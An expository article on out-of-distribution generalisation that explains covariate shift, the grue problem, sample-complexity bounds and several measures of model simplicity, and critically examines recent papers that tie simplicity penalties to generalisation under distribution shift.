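# Out-of-distribution generalisation through simplicity: measures of simplicity and sample-complexity guarantees

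## Why training data do not settle what a model does on new kinds of input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then installed for a new user, who receives different messages. Many models can fit the same training data perfectly and still disagree on other inputs. One old idea is to trust the simplest of these models. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, and Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, have turned versions of that idea into theorems about how many training examples suffice for OOD generalisation.

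### Source, target and the cost of being wrong

The source distribution is the probability distribution that produces the training examples. The target distribution is a different one, which produces the examples on which people will use and judge the model. Ge and colleagues assume covariate shift, which means that the inputs X follow different distributions, P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), but the output Y given the input follows the same distribution in both, P_S(Y | X) = P_T(Y | X). For the spam filter, this would mean that the new user's email differs from the old users' email, but they would all agree about which messages are spam.

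A model in this setting gives a probability to each possible output. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the output that occurred. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples.

One of the available models, the true model, is the law that generated the outputs. A model's excess risk is its expected loss on the target minus the true model's, so a model with excess risk near zero does about as well on the target as any model could. Sample complexity is the number of training examples that is enough to bring the error below a stated level with a stated probability.

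With unlimited training data, maximum likelihood would return a model with the lowest possible expected loss on the source distribution. There may be many such models, because predictions on inputs that the source never produces don't affect this loss. A model is source-compatible if it would fit unlimited source data as well as the true model does. The OOD problem is to pick the true model from among the source-compatible ones.

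### Cats, dogs and one red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues give an example of how many different rules can fit the same training data. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and by accident every training photo has a red top-left pixel. The network then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

The variable a is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and p is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. We want the network to learn a, but it might instead have learned a XOR p, which equals a when p is 0 and the opposite of a when p is 1.

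| Photo | Appears in training? | Answer of the rule "a" | Answer of the rule "a XOR p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | yes | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | yes | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | no | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | no | dog | cat |

The two rules agree on every photo the source can produce but disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel. More training photos would not help distinguish the rules, because they would all have the red pixel too.

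Suppose the people labelling the photos mislabel one in a hundred at random, and each model gives 99% to its preferred answer. On the source, both models have an average loss of 0.056. On photos with a yellow pixel, the true model's average loss is still 0.056, while the XOR model's is 4.56, an excess risk of about 4.5. A model that gave each animal 50% would have a loss of only 0.69.

The pixel never varies during training, so it carries no information about the animal there. This differs from the better-known problem of spurious features, which predict the output in the source but not in the target. A sofa in the background could be one, if most of the training cats were photographed at home. A search for suspicious correlations in the training set would find the sofa but not the pixel.

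Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a practical image classifier to fail in this way, but they object that standard learning theory can't explain why it wouldn't. They point out that a network can represent the two rules about equally easily. Even with the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the set of available rules fixed, the outcome depends on which rules the learning algorithm favours by default.

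### Grue, and why "simple" depends on the vocabulary

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions, but an emerald examined in 2031 would be green under the first and blue under the second.

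Goodman argued that Occam's razor (the principle of preferring simpler explanations) can't rule out "grue" just because its definition includes an arbitrary date, since which words need a date depends on which words are basic. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need "green" explained to them as "grue until 2030, and bleen thereafter". The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* show that each pair of words can define the other pair by a formula of exactly the same shape.

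The same trick works on the photos. Let q stand for a XOR p, and suppose the learner receives q and p instead of a and p. The XOR rule becomes "q", which uses one feature, and the correct rule becomes "q XOR p", which uses two. A learner that prefers rules with fewer features would pick the correct rule in the original encoding and the XOR rule in the new one, even though the photos are the same.

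Goodman proposed breaking the tie by projecting the words with a good record of past projections, which he called entrenched. Richard Swinburne observed that a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date to see that it is grue. Similarly, you can recognise a cat in a photo with the corner covered up, but you can't evaluate "cat XOR pixel colour" without seeing that corner. Aaronson and colleagues build in roughly this kind of asymmetry by assuming that the world comes to a learner already divided into distinguished features. This seems reasonable for pixels, but it is still an assumption, and anyone who says "choose the simplest model" has to say what simplicity is measured in.

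### What the classical theory guarantees

Learning theory did find a connection between simplicity and prediction in the 1980s, and it's easy to read too much into it. The theorem concerns a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The learner sees m examples, which come independently from a fixed distribution, and returns any rule in H that fits them all exactly. Such a rule is an interpolator. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), show that with probability at least 1 − δ the returned rule has error no greater than ε, provided that

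m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

They credit the result to Vapnik and to their own earlier paper, *Occam's razor* (1987).

In the proof, a rule is called bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule is correct on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them is correct on all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound above.

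A string of 100 bits can describe at most 2^100 rules, or about 10^30, and ln(2^100) is 69.3. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. The bound is then 72.31/0.01, or about 7,232 examples, to rule out every bad candidate among the 10^30. Doubling the description length to 200 bits raises the figure to about 14,163, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds fewer than 400 examples.

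Restricting a learner to simple rules leaves few rules to count, because there are few short strings to describe them. Kearns and Vazirani, in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, describe this as compression. A short rule that reproduces the labels of a long list of examples encodes those labels in fewer bits, and they prove that a learner that reliably finds such rules will also predict well. They call the result a justification of Occam's principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

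The guarantee depends on the restriction to H. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the theorem does not justify Occam's razor as most people understand it, which is a preference for the simpler of two rules that fit equally well. The guarantee covers every rule in H that fits the data, including the complicated ones. H can contain any 2^100 rules, however complicated, and the same 7,232 examples suffice as long as the rules are chosen before seeing the data and the correct one is among them.

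Counting the rules does not work for infinite classes, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane, so the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces ln|H|. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of those inputs, some rule in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in their sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, and their formula gives about 24,800 examples for the same ε and δ as before. Large neural networks typically have such a large VC dimension that the bound is useless for them even when the source and target distributions are the same. Aaronson and colleagues list this gap separately from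 the OOD problem.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of this assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Blumer and colleagues fix one distribution P, draw the examples from P and measure the error under P.

The XOR rule shows what goes wrong when the training examples and the target come from different distributions. The proof relies on each new training example having some chance of exposing a bad rule. The XOR rule has an error of 100% on the target but zero on the source, so it fits all m training examples with probability 1, for every m. The theorem still holds, but it only shows that both rules do well on photos with a red pixel, which doesn't help on the target.

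A natural repair is to add a term for how far apart the two distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound of this kind. For every rule h in a class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½·d(S, T) + c.

Here c is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. Two rules in H may disagree with different probabilities on source and target inputs, and the discrepancy d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of rules in H. It involves no labels, so one can estimate it from unlabelled source and target data. The bound does not assume covariate shift, but c is small only if some rule in H has low error on both source and target.

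In the pixel example, c is zero because the correct rule makes no mistakes anywhere (ignoring the labelling slips). But the correct rule and the XOR rule never disagree on a source photo and always disagree on a target photo, so their disagreement rates on the two differ by 1, and d(S, T) takes its maximum value of 2. The bound is then target error ≤ 0 + 1 + 0, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

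Choosing a different discrepancy would not fix this, as long as the bound applies to every rule in H and depends only on source error and the distance between the distributions. The correct rule and the XOR rule have the same source error, and the pair of distributions is the same for both, so they must get the same bound. That bound has to be at least 1 because the XOR rule is always wrong on the target. A useful guarantee would need a smaller bound for the correct rule than for the XOR rule, and the source data give no basis for that difference.

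Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved a general limit of this sort in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They considered learners that get labelled source data and unlabelled target data, under three assumptions. The first is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, the second is that some rule in the class has low error on both, and the third is covariate shift. If either of the first two is dropped, no such learner is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining two. The pixel example satisfies covariate shift and has a perfect joint rule, but its source and target inputs are not similar.

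A thought experiment, much simpler than their proofs, illustrates the problem. Imagine one world in which the correct label follows the animal, and another in which it follows "animal XOR pixel colour", perhaps because the people there speak a grue-like language. Covariate shift holds in both worlds. The labelled training photos and the unlabelled target photos are the same in both, so a learner cannot tell which world it is in. Any answer it gives for a photo with a yellow pixel is right in exactly one of the two worlds. Its target error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them.

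Giving more weight to training examples that resemble target inputs, the usual workaround, does not solve this problem. Ben-David and colleagues show that there are tasks that look identical to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on another. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of samples required can increase without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

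### Betting on the simplest model that fits

So a learner needs some extra assumption that connects the source to the target. Ge and colleagues propose simplicity. They pick a simplicity measure R, a function that gives each model a number, lower for simpler models. They then assume that the true model has the smallest R of all the source-compatible models. In the thought experiment, this means assuming that labels follow the animal, provided that R is lower for "animal" than for "animal XOR pixel colour".

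Regularised maximum likelihood is a practical way to find the simplest model. It chooses the model that minimises the average training loss plus λR, where λ > 0 sets the strength of the preference for simplicity. The training loss rules out models that are wrong on the source distribution, and the R term is meant to choose among models that fit the data equally well.

This proposal makes a claim about the world and a claim about learning, and they need different kinds of support. The claim about the world is that the true model is the simplest source-compatible one under the chosen R. No amount of source data can test this claim, because all the rival models fit that data equally well by definition. Target data or knowledge of how the outputs are produced could test it. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether there is any general reason to expect the truth to be simple. *Statistical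 learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) examines whether results like the Blumer bound can provide such a reason.

The claim about learning is that a procedure can find the simplest source-compatible model from a finite number of examples. This claim is open to proof, but it isn't obvious. With finite data, the average training loss is only an estimate of the source loss, so a model that isn't source-compatible can have a lower training loss than one that is, by chance. If λ, the weight on the simplicity penalty, is too large, the learner will choose "Every photo shows a dog" despite its errors, because it is simpler than either of the rules in the pixel example. If λ is too small, chance differences in fit can outweigh the preference for simplicity. Ge and colleagues prove theorems about the claim about learning, taking the claim about the world as a premise. In the grue-speakers'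 world, a learner that met every condition on sample size and λ would still return the wrong rule.

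## Choosing a measure of simplicity

Anyone who uses regularised maximum likelihood has to choose R before training starts. The usual candidates mostly rank a straight line as simpler than a wiggly curve, but their rankings differ much more for models that fit the same training data, which are the models R is needed to choose between.

A version of the pixel example shows this and is small enough to solve by hand. Let x1 be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let x2 be +1 for a red pixel and −1 for a yellow one. The true model outputs x1, and every training photo has x2 = +1. In this notation the XOR rule is the product x1·x2, which equals x1 when the pixel is red and −x1 when it is yellow. Consider all models of the form

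f = w1·x1 + w12·x1·x2.

On the training photos f equals (w1 + w12)·x1, so every model with w1 + w12 = 1 fits perfectly. On photos with a yellow pixel f equals (w1 − w12)·x1, which is x1 if w1 = 1 and −x1 if w1 = 0. Here is how five measures rate three of the models that fit:

| Measure | x1 | ½·x1 + ½·x1·x2 | x1·x2 | Lowest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | the half-and-half model |
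| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | a tie |
| Polynomial degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | x1 |
| Number of features used | 1 | 2 | 2 | x1 |
| Symbols in the formula | 1 | 9 | 3 | x1 |

(The nine symbols are those of x1 × (1 + x2) / 2.)

In training, x1 and x1·x2 are equal on every photo, so the sum of squares is smallest when the weight is split evenly between them, at w1 = w12 = ½. That model outputs 0, halfway between cat and dog, for every photo with a yellow pixel. The sum of absolute weights equals 1 for every w1 between 0 and 1, so a learner that minimises it could end up anywhere between always right and always wrong on yellow pixels, depending on details such as where the optimiser started.

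All these learners have the same data and candidate models, and zero training error. They differ only in their measure of simplicity, which determines how they behave out of distribution.

### Description length

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f in a fixed general-purpose programming language. For a fixed language, K(f) depends only on the function, so rewriting the program or rearranging a network's weights doesn't change it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching to another language changes K by at most a constant c, which is the same for every function. This constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

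The constant matters because R is used to rank models, and the constant can reverse a ranking. Two functions are certain to keep their order in the new language only if their complexities differ by more than 2c, because one could rise by c while the other falls by c. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the gap must exceed 2,000 bits. The formulas "x1" and "x1·x2" differ by only two symbols, so a language with x1·x2 as a built-in word would reverse their order, much as a language with "grue" as a built-in word does for colours.

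There is also no algorithm that computes K. The length of any program that produces the object is an upper bound, but showing that no shorter program exists requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of them run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those. The usual fix is to count only programs that finish within set limits on time and memory. This version is computable, though usually too slow to compute in practice, and it falls towards K as the limits rise.

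The code length of a neural network depends on how researchers encode its weights and which weights they treat as probable beforehand. A measure can be well justified in theory and still be of little use in training. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are codes for transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that match the time- and memory-limited version of K up to a constant. They also built a trainable objective on this principle. On an algorithmic task, a solution they constructed by hand scored well on the objective and generalised strongly, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such solutions.

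### The size of the weights

The squared parameter norm is the sum of the squares of all the weights. It takes one pass over the weights to compute, and adding it to the training loss gives weight decay, one of the most common regularisers. It is also the standard example in the theory of Ge and colleagues. Renumbering the hidden units or rotating the whole weight vector does not change the norm.

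The weakness of the squared norm is that it depends on the weights, not just on the function they compute. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10 leaves every output the same. For example, the network a·ReLU(b·x) computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 0.1 and b = 10, but its squared norm is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second.

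A learner that minimises the norm chooses the scaling with the smallest norm, and this affects what it learns in the cat and dog example. Suppose a network stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, w1 = a·b and w12 = c·d. For a fixed product, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|a·b|. The smallest squared norm is therefore 2|w1| + 2|w12|, which is the same for every w1 between 0 and 1. If the network stores each coefficient as a product of three weights, the smallest squared norm is 3|w1|^(2/3) + 3|w12|^(2/3). This is 3.78 for the half-and-half model and 3 for both x1 and x1·x2, so the learner returns either the true function or one that gives the exact opposite answer on yellow pixels. The three networks can represent the same functions, and the learner minimises the squared parameter norm in each case, so the results differ only because the networks store the coefficients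 differently.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested how well such measures rank real networks by generalisation. They combined each complexity measure with a measure of sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss. Among pairs of trained networks in which one was lower on both measures, they counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss). This contradiction rate would be about 50% by chance.

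When sharpness was measured over fairly large perturbations, the parameter norm did well within a single architecture. Its contradiction rate was 3.0% for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the small photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Pooling four architectures raised the rate to 29.9%. The function norm, an alternative that measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs, had rates of 1.5% and 2.1% in the same two settings. Changing the weights affects the function norm only if it also changes the function the network computes.

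Rescaling can't fully explain the parameter norm's bad result, because the path norm also did badly. The path norm multiplies the weights along every route from input to output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. Rescaling layers doesn't change it, yet its contradiction rate on the pooled networks was 36.8%. The function norm had a contradiction rate of 31.3% on a WideResNet without batch normalisation (a common step that standardises the signals inside a network), where no pair of measures worked well. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a penalty such as weight decay can improve training without being a reliable way to compare finished networks.

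These tests all use new data from the training distribution, so they could not reveal a defect of the function norm in OOD generalisation. Source-compatible models give the same outputs on source inputs, so if the reference inputs come from the source, the function norm is the same for all of them. Adding the two yellow-pixel inputs to the reference set in the cat and dog example makes the sum of squared outputs 2 + 2(2w1 − 1)², which is smallest at w1 = ½, again the half-and-half model.

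### Features used and polynomial degree

Aaronson and colleagues measure a rule's simplicity by the number of input features that affect its output. They write Feat(h) for the set of features on which the rule h depends, and call h k-sparse if this set has at most k features. Renaming the features or changing the units of any one feature doesn't change the count.

Counting the features a rule depends on can take a lot of computation. To show that a rule ignores a feature, you have to check that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. This can require 2^(n−1) comparisons for n yes/no features. A learner searching for a 3-sparse rule among 1,000 features has about 166 million sets of three to consider. The count is also crude, because a feature with a tiny effect counts as much as the most important one. A typical image network responds at least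 slightly to every pixel, so nearly all such networks would count as equally complex.

Mixing the features causes more trouble. If a learner receives u = (x1 + x2)/2 and v = (x1 − x2)/2 instead of x1 and x2, the true rule x1 becomes u + v, which uses two features rather than one. Aaronson and colleagues note that the first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in this way. Their alternative is the subspace junta, a rule of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W turns the n inputs into k weighted sums and g is any function of those sums. The smallest possible k stays the same under any reversible linear mixing of the inputs.

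In the cat and dog example, this robustness leaves the measure unable to distinguish x1 from x1·x2. The single sum x1 + 2·x2 takes a different value (3, 1, −1 or −3) on each of the four possible inputs, so any rule can be written as a function g of it, and both x1 and x1·x2 have k = 1. Restricting g to a single threshold breaks the tie, since x1 is a threshold of one weighted sum and x1·x2 isn't. Aaronson and colleagues restrict g for a related reason, as the class of subspace juntas otherwise has infinite VC dimension.

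Polynomial degree handles mixing better. Any function of inputs that are ±1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of distinct inputs, each product with a coefficient. The degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term with a nonzero coefficient. Recoding −1 and +1 as 0 and 1 doesn't change the degree, and u + v has degree 1, just as x1 does. Computing all the coefficients of an arbitrary function of n inputs requires its value at all 2^n combinations of input values, about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30.

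The degree profile is a finer measure than degree alone, and *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) uses it to define the simplest interpolator. The profile lists the sum of squared coefficients at each degree. Of two functions, the simpler is the one with the smaller sum at the highest degree where their profiles differ. A model with w12 = 0.1 is then simpler than one with w12 = 0.2, though both have degree 2.

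A model with the lowest degree profile never depends on an input that was constant in training, because replacing that input with its constant value in the polynomial keeps the fit and lowers the profile. This is what we want when the constant input is an irrelevant pixel. But if the true function uses that input, the lowest-profile model is certain to be wrong, as *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) points out. For example, if the labels follow x1·x2 but x2 was always 1 in training, a learner that minimises degree returns x1.

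### Program length in a restricted language

Using a language in which every program finishes can make description length computable. A learner can then try programs in order of length and stop at the first that fits all the training examples. The search always ends if some program fits, but it can take a very long time, since there are about two trillion bit strings of up to 40 bits.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) does this with C-RASP, a small language for counting operations that a transformer can carry out. A C-RASP program's complexity depends on the precision of its numbers and on how many attention heads it corresponds to. Attention heads are the units a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. Any such measure depends on the language's instructions, but not on how a network arranges its weights to compute a given function.

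A rule can have a short program and a high degree. The rule "output 1 if all the bits are 1" has degree 20 on 20 bits, and its polynomial has more than a million terms, but it takes one line in RASP-L, another language modelled on transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses this rule to argue against degree as a description of what transformers learn. In the experiment, the last five bits never varied in training. The lowest-degree model would have ignored those bits, but the trained transformer did not behave like that model.

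### Effective degree

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, look for a measure that works for any architecture, takes little enough compute to use on large networks and can serve as a training penalty. They adapt polynomial degree. To avoid fitting a polynomial in thousands of input variables, they examine the network along straight lines through input space.

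The procedure starts with two data points, x and x′. The network makes predictions at several blends αx + (1 − α)x′, with α running from 0 to 1. For photos these are cross-fades, and for text they are blends of the numerical vectors that represent the words. A least-squares fit then approximates the predictions along the line by a sum of Chebyshev polynomials,

c0·T0(t) + c1·T1(t) + … + cK·TK(t), with t = 2α − 1.

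Here T0 = 1, T1 = t, T2 = 2t² − 1, and each later polynomial is 2t times the previous one minus the one before that. These polynomials are orthogonal (with a suitable weighting, the product of any two different ones averages to zero), which keeps the estimated coefficients stable. Placing more of the blends near the two ends also helps. When Zhang and colleagues used the measure in training with 15 points per line, test accuracy was 78.4% with evenly spaced points and about 90% with points clustered at the ends.

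The effective degree of the line is the sum of k·|ck| over all k. The effective degree of the network is the average over many random pairs of data points, and also over outputs if the network has several. A straight-line prediction t has effective degree 1, and the rapidly oscillating T5 has 5. The mixture 0.9·T1 + 0.1·T5 has ordinary degree 5 but effective degree 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, because a small high-degree term adds only a little. Doubling the outputs doubles the effective degree, so a normalised version divides by the sum of the |ck| to prevent this. Both versions depend only on the network's outputs, so rescaling the layers of a ReLU network in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged doesn't affect them.

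To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, three times each. The correlation between effective degree and the generalisation gap (here training accuracy minus test accuracy) was 0.94. Two versions of sharpness correlated less strongly, even after the researchers chose the best perturbation size for each. The parameter norm correlated negatively, so networks with smaller weights tended to have larger gaps.

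CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. When it was fine-tuned on the ImageNet photo collection, effective degree again correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness correlated negatively. The result reported for effective degree was also the best among its raw and normalised versions.

Cheng and colleagues had more success than Zhang and colleagues with both sharpness and the parameter norm, also using ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. Weight decay may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues think it keeps the layers' scales balanced and so makes the norm more informative, and Zhang and colleagues used very little of it in this test, at most 0.00001. Neither group compared effective degree with the function norm, which looks like the strongest alternative to it.

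Using effective degree as the R in training gave these results:

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 90.82% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet, original recipe | 71.37% | 72.76% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet, stronger recipe | 74.42% | 75.01% |
| BERT language model, RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70.28% | 71.12% |

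On CIFAR-10, the simplicity penalty reached 90.82% accuracy, while training methods that penalise sharpness reached only 87.85%. On RTE, the gain from the simplicity penalty is smaller than the variation between training runs. In theory, the penalty roughly doubles training time. In practice, it increased the time per epoch on CIFAR-10 from 6.14 to 9.75 seconds, but this was with four points per line, a setting that needs less computation and reached 90.18%.

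None of the tests so far involves distribution shift. The clearest one that does is the fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet, followed by tests on five collections of images that differ from ImageNet in various ways. For the more accurate of the two CLIP models they tested, the results were:

| Test images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 81.35% | 82.19% |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photos | 70.89% | 72.04% |
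| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 65.32% | 66.30% |
| ImageNet-A, photos chosen to be hard | 36.63% | 39.81% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 45.45% | 47.53% |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 50.14% | 50.76% |

Average accuracy over the five shifted sets rose from 53.69% to 55.29%. The gain is consistent but is weak evidence that simplicity helps with distribution shift in particular. The penalty removed 3.5% of the errors on the shifted sets and 4.5% of those on ordinary ImageNet photos, so much of the OOD improvement may come from a better classifier in general. CLIP had also seen a vast range of captioned images before the fine-tuning, probably including many sketches.

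A looser test of distribution shift used four video games from the Procgen benchmark. Agents trained with the penalty on 500 levels did better on unseen levels in three games, and learned faster in the fourth, than agents trained without it. However, the same generator produces all the levels, so the test is close to one of ordinary generalisation.

Zhang and colleagues designed the last test to make the method fail. They joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photos of cars and trucks, so that either half alone determined the label. When the digits were randomised at test time, accuracy fell to 48.05% without the penalty and 47.95% with it. Randomising the vehicles instead did not change either network's accuracy, because both had learned to use the easy digit and ignore the vehicle.

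Effective degree also fails to separate the models in the cat and dog example. Every training input has x2 = +1, so every point on a line between two training inputs does too, and all the models that fit make the same predictions there. Zhang and colleagues prove that random lines preserve the ordering of polynomials by degree, but they assume that the data spread out in every direction of the input space, and a constant feature violates this. Including lines to yellow-pixel inputs would not be enough. Six lines join the four possible inputs. For w1 between ½ and 1, the line with x2 = −1 has effective degree 2w1 − 1, the two lines with x1 constant have 1 − w1 each, and the other three have 1 each. The total is 4 for every such w1, so the truth still ties with the half-and-half model. The normalised version would favour the truth over the models between these two, so the ranking depends on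 whether the measure is normalised.

### Conditions on R in the main theorem

The guarantees of Ge and colleagues cover only some of these measures. They require R to be never negative, and zero when all the parameters are zero. R must also be convex, which means that its value at the midpoint of two models is at most the average of its values at those models. It must also be smooth, which means that its gradients at two models differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the models. This rules out jumps and kinks.

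The squared parameter norm meets all these conditions, with L = 2. Ge and colleagues give two other examples. One is a squared norm over groups of parameters, but their formula equals the ordinary squared norm. The other is the Huberised sum of absolute weights, which replaces the kink of |w| at zero with a small parabola. The plain sum of absolute weights is convex but doesn't qualify because of that kink.

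Feature count is neither convex nor smooth. The models x1 and x1·x2 use one and two features, but their midpoint uses two, which is more than the average of 1.5. The count also jumps from one to two as soon as w12 moves away from zero. Polynomial degree is neither convex nor smooth for the same reasons, and program length isn't smooth in the parameters either. Effective degree has kinks wherever a coefficient ck passes through zero, and there is no reason to expect it to be convex for a deep network.

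The theorem therefore excludes the measures that gave the right answer in the cat and dog example. The measures it allows can satisfy every condition on R and still violate the theorem's main premise, that the true model has the lowest R among the source-compatible ones. Both the squared norm and the Huberised sum do this in the example. If the parabola covers weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the Huberised sum is 0.95 for the true model and 0.90 for every model with w1 between 0.1 and 0.9.

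Giving w12 a heavier penalty helps. With R = w1² + 9·w12², the minimum is at w1 = 0.9 and the output for a yellow pixel is 0.8·x1, which gives the right animal, though the learned model still differs slightly from the true one. R = w12² meets every condition on R and has its minimum exactly at the true model, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that the pixel is irrelevant.

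## Checking whether trained networks pick the simplest model that fits

Many networks generalise even though their training loss doesn't penalise complexity. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a training procedure to return simple functions. Ge and colleagues ran two small experiments to test whether the networks that generalise out of distribution are the simple ones.

### Circles in combinations missing from the training data

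For the first experiment they trained a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The images were 28 pixels square and showed a circle that was blue or red and large or small, on a light or dark background. These three attributes give eight classes, but the 200,000 training images came from only four: a base class with a large blue circle and the three classes that differ from it in one attribute. Red circles, for example, appeared in only one training class, so they were always large.

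Ge and colleagues then had the model generate images from the other four classes, which differ from the base in two or three attributes, and it generated all of them accurately. Its final mean squared error in predicting the noise on images from these classes was between 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

It is less obvious that the model found the simplest rule. If each attribute is coded as 0 in the base class and 1 otherwise, the product of any two attributes is zero in every training image, so including such products in a model doesn't change its fit to those images. The model with the lowest polynomial degree in the attributes leaves them out and adds up the effects of the separate changes.

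A large circle covers a ring of pixels that a small one doesn't. Making a large blue circle red changes these pixels from blue to red, and shrinking it changes them from blue to background. Adding both changes to the original blue gives background plus red minus blue, so the lowest-degree model would draw a discoloured ring around a small red circle. The correct picture has plain background there, which requires the product of colour and size. The trained network drew the correct picture, so it did not learn the lowest-degree model, although the model it learned may well be the simplest by some other measure.

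Ge and colleagues didn't measure the simplicity of the diffusion model or compare it with a rival model, but they did both for a much smaller network.

### The identity map on the corners of a cube

The second experiment replaced each class with a corner of a cube, such as (0, 1, 0), and trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units to output its own input. Ge and colleagues drew 100 inputs around each of the same four source corners, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, and tested the network near the other four corners.

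Averaged over ten runs, the final loss was 0.0006 in training and between 0.0036 and 0.0156 at the four target corners. If this loss averages over the three coordinates, the typical error at the worst corner was about 0.12 per coordinate, on a cube with side length 1. The network came close to the identity map at the target corners, but its loss there was 6 to 26 times the training loss.

To get rivals that fit the source but fail on the target, Ge and colleagues trained networks on 400 correct examples near the source corners plus 400 altered ones near the target corners. They altered the outputs in three ways:

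| Kind of rival | Trials | Output for an input x near target corner t |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80 | x − t + r, with r a random point whose coordinates lie between 0 and 2 |
| Permutation | 20 | x − t + r, with r a randomly chosen corner of the cube |
| Interpolation | 11 | α((1, 1, 1) − x) + (1 − α)x, for α = 0, 0.1, …, 1 |

Ge and colleagues trained ten networks per trial, or 1,110 in all, and compared the sum of all squared weights and biases in each. The rival networks consistently had larger sums than the networks trained only on the source. They conclude that simplicity is a key factor in OOD generalisation.

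The comparison would favour the source-only network even if the extra 400 outputs were correct. Any network that fits all 800 examples also fits the 400 source examples, so the smallest norm among networks that fit all 800 can't be lower than the smallest norm among networks that fit the 400.

The trained networks may also have norms far above the smallest possible. By default PyTorch, the software that Ge and colleagues used, draws each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. For this network, the squares add up to about 58 on average before training. An exact identity map needs only 12, because it can write each coordinate as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), using six hidden units with an incoming and an outgoing weight of size 1 each, and set everything else to zero. Ge and colleagues mention no weight decay, and without it nothing in the training loss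 pushes the sum from 58 towards 12. The final norms may mostly reflect how far training had to move the weights, which is further for a network that must also learn abrupt changes between neighbouring corners.

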